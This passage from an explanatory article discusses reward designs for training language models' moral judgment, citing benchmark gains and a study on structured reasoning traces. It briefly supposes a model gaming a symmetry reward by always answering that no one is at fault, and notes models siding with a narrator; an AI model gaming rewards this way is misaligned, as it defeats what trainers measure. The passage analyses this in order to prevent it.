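This method also rewards a kind of consistency, but across different claims rather than repetitions of one question. If a model misjudges one claim about honesty but gets most of the related ones right, its judgments of the others can correct the mistake. That works best where the model is already mostly right. On a benchmark that leaves out ambiguous cases, the method raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. It would offer little protection against a widespread bias. If a model were too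 lenient toward everyone with good intentions, for example, its lenient labels would predict one another very well, so the method would reward them.

#### When the reward says little about the conflict

A general-purpose reward may do little for moral judgment on its own. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, trained a very small Qwen model on requests in which values conflict, such as writing an advertisement that hides a charger's low power. The model scored 25%, 42% and 44% on three tests of morality and safety after only reinforcement learning from an existing reward model. It scored 42%, 54% and 64% when it learned from three stronger models' structured reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. In these traces, the stronger models weighed the conflicting values, narrowed the options and then chose an action.

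Ordinary traces from the same stronger models helped much less, so the structure seems to matter. But the second test has only two possible answers, so 54% is barely better than guessing. Because the model is so small, the experiment is better evidence about how to teach basic moral classification than about how to improve advice on hard cases.

#### Rewarding the same verdict from both sides

A developer without an answer key could base part of the reward on retellings. The model would judge each quarrel twice, with the same facts told from each person's point of view, and earn that part of the reward only if both verdicts assigned blame the same way. This would directly discourage siding with the narrator, which rewarding good arguments failed to do. As with majority rewards, the model could still earn it by answering "no one is at fault" every time, so the developer should mix in quarrels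 where people overwhelmingly blame one side.
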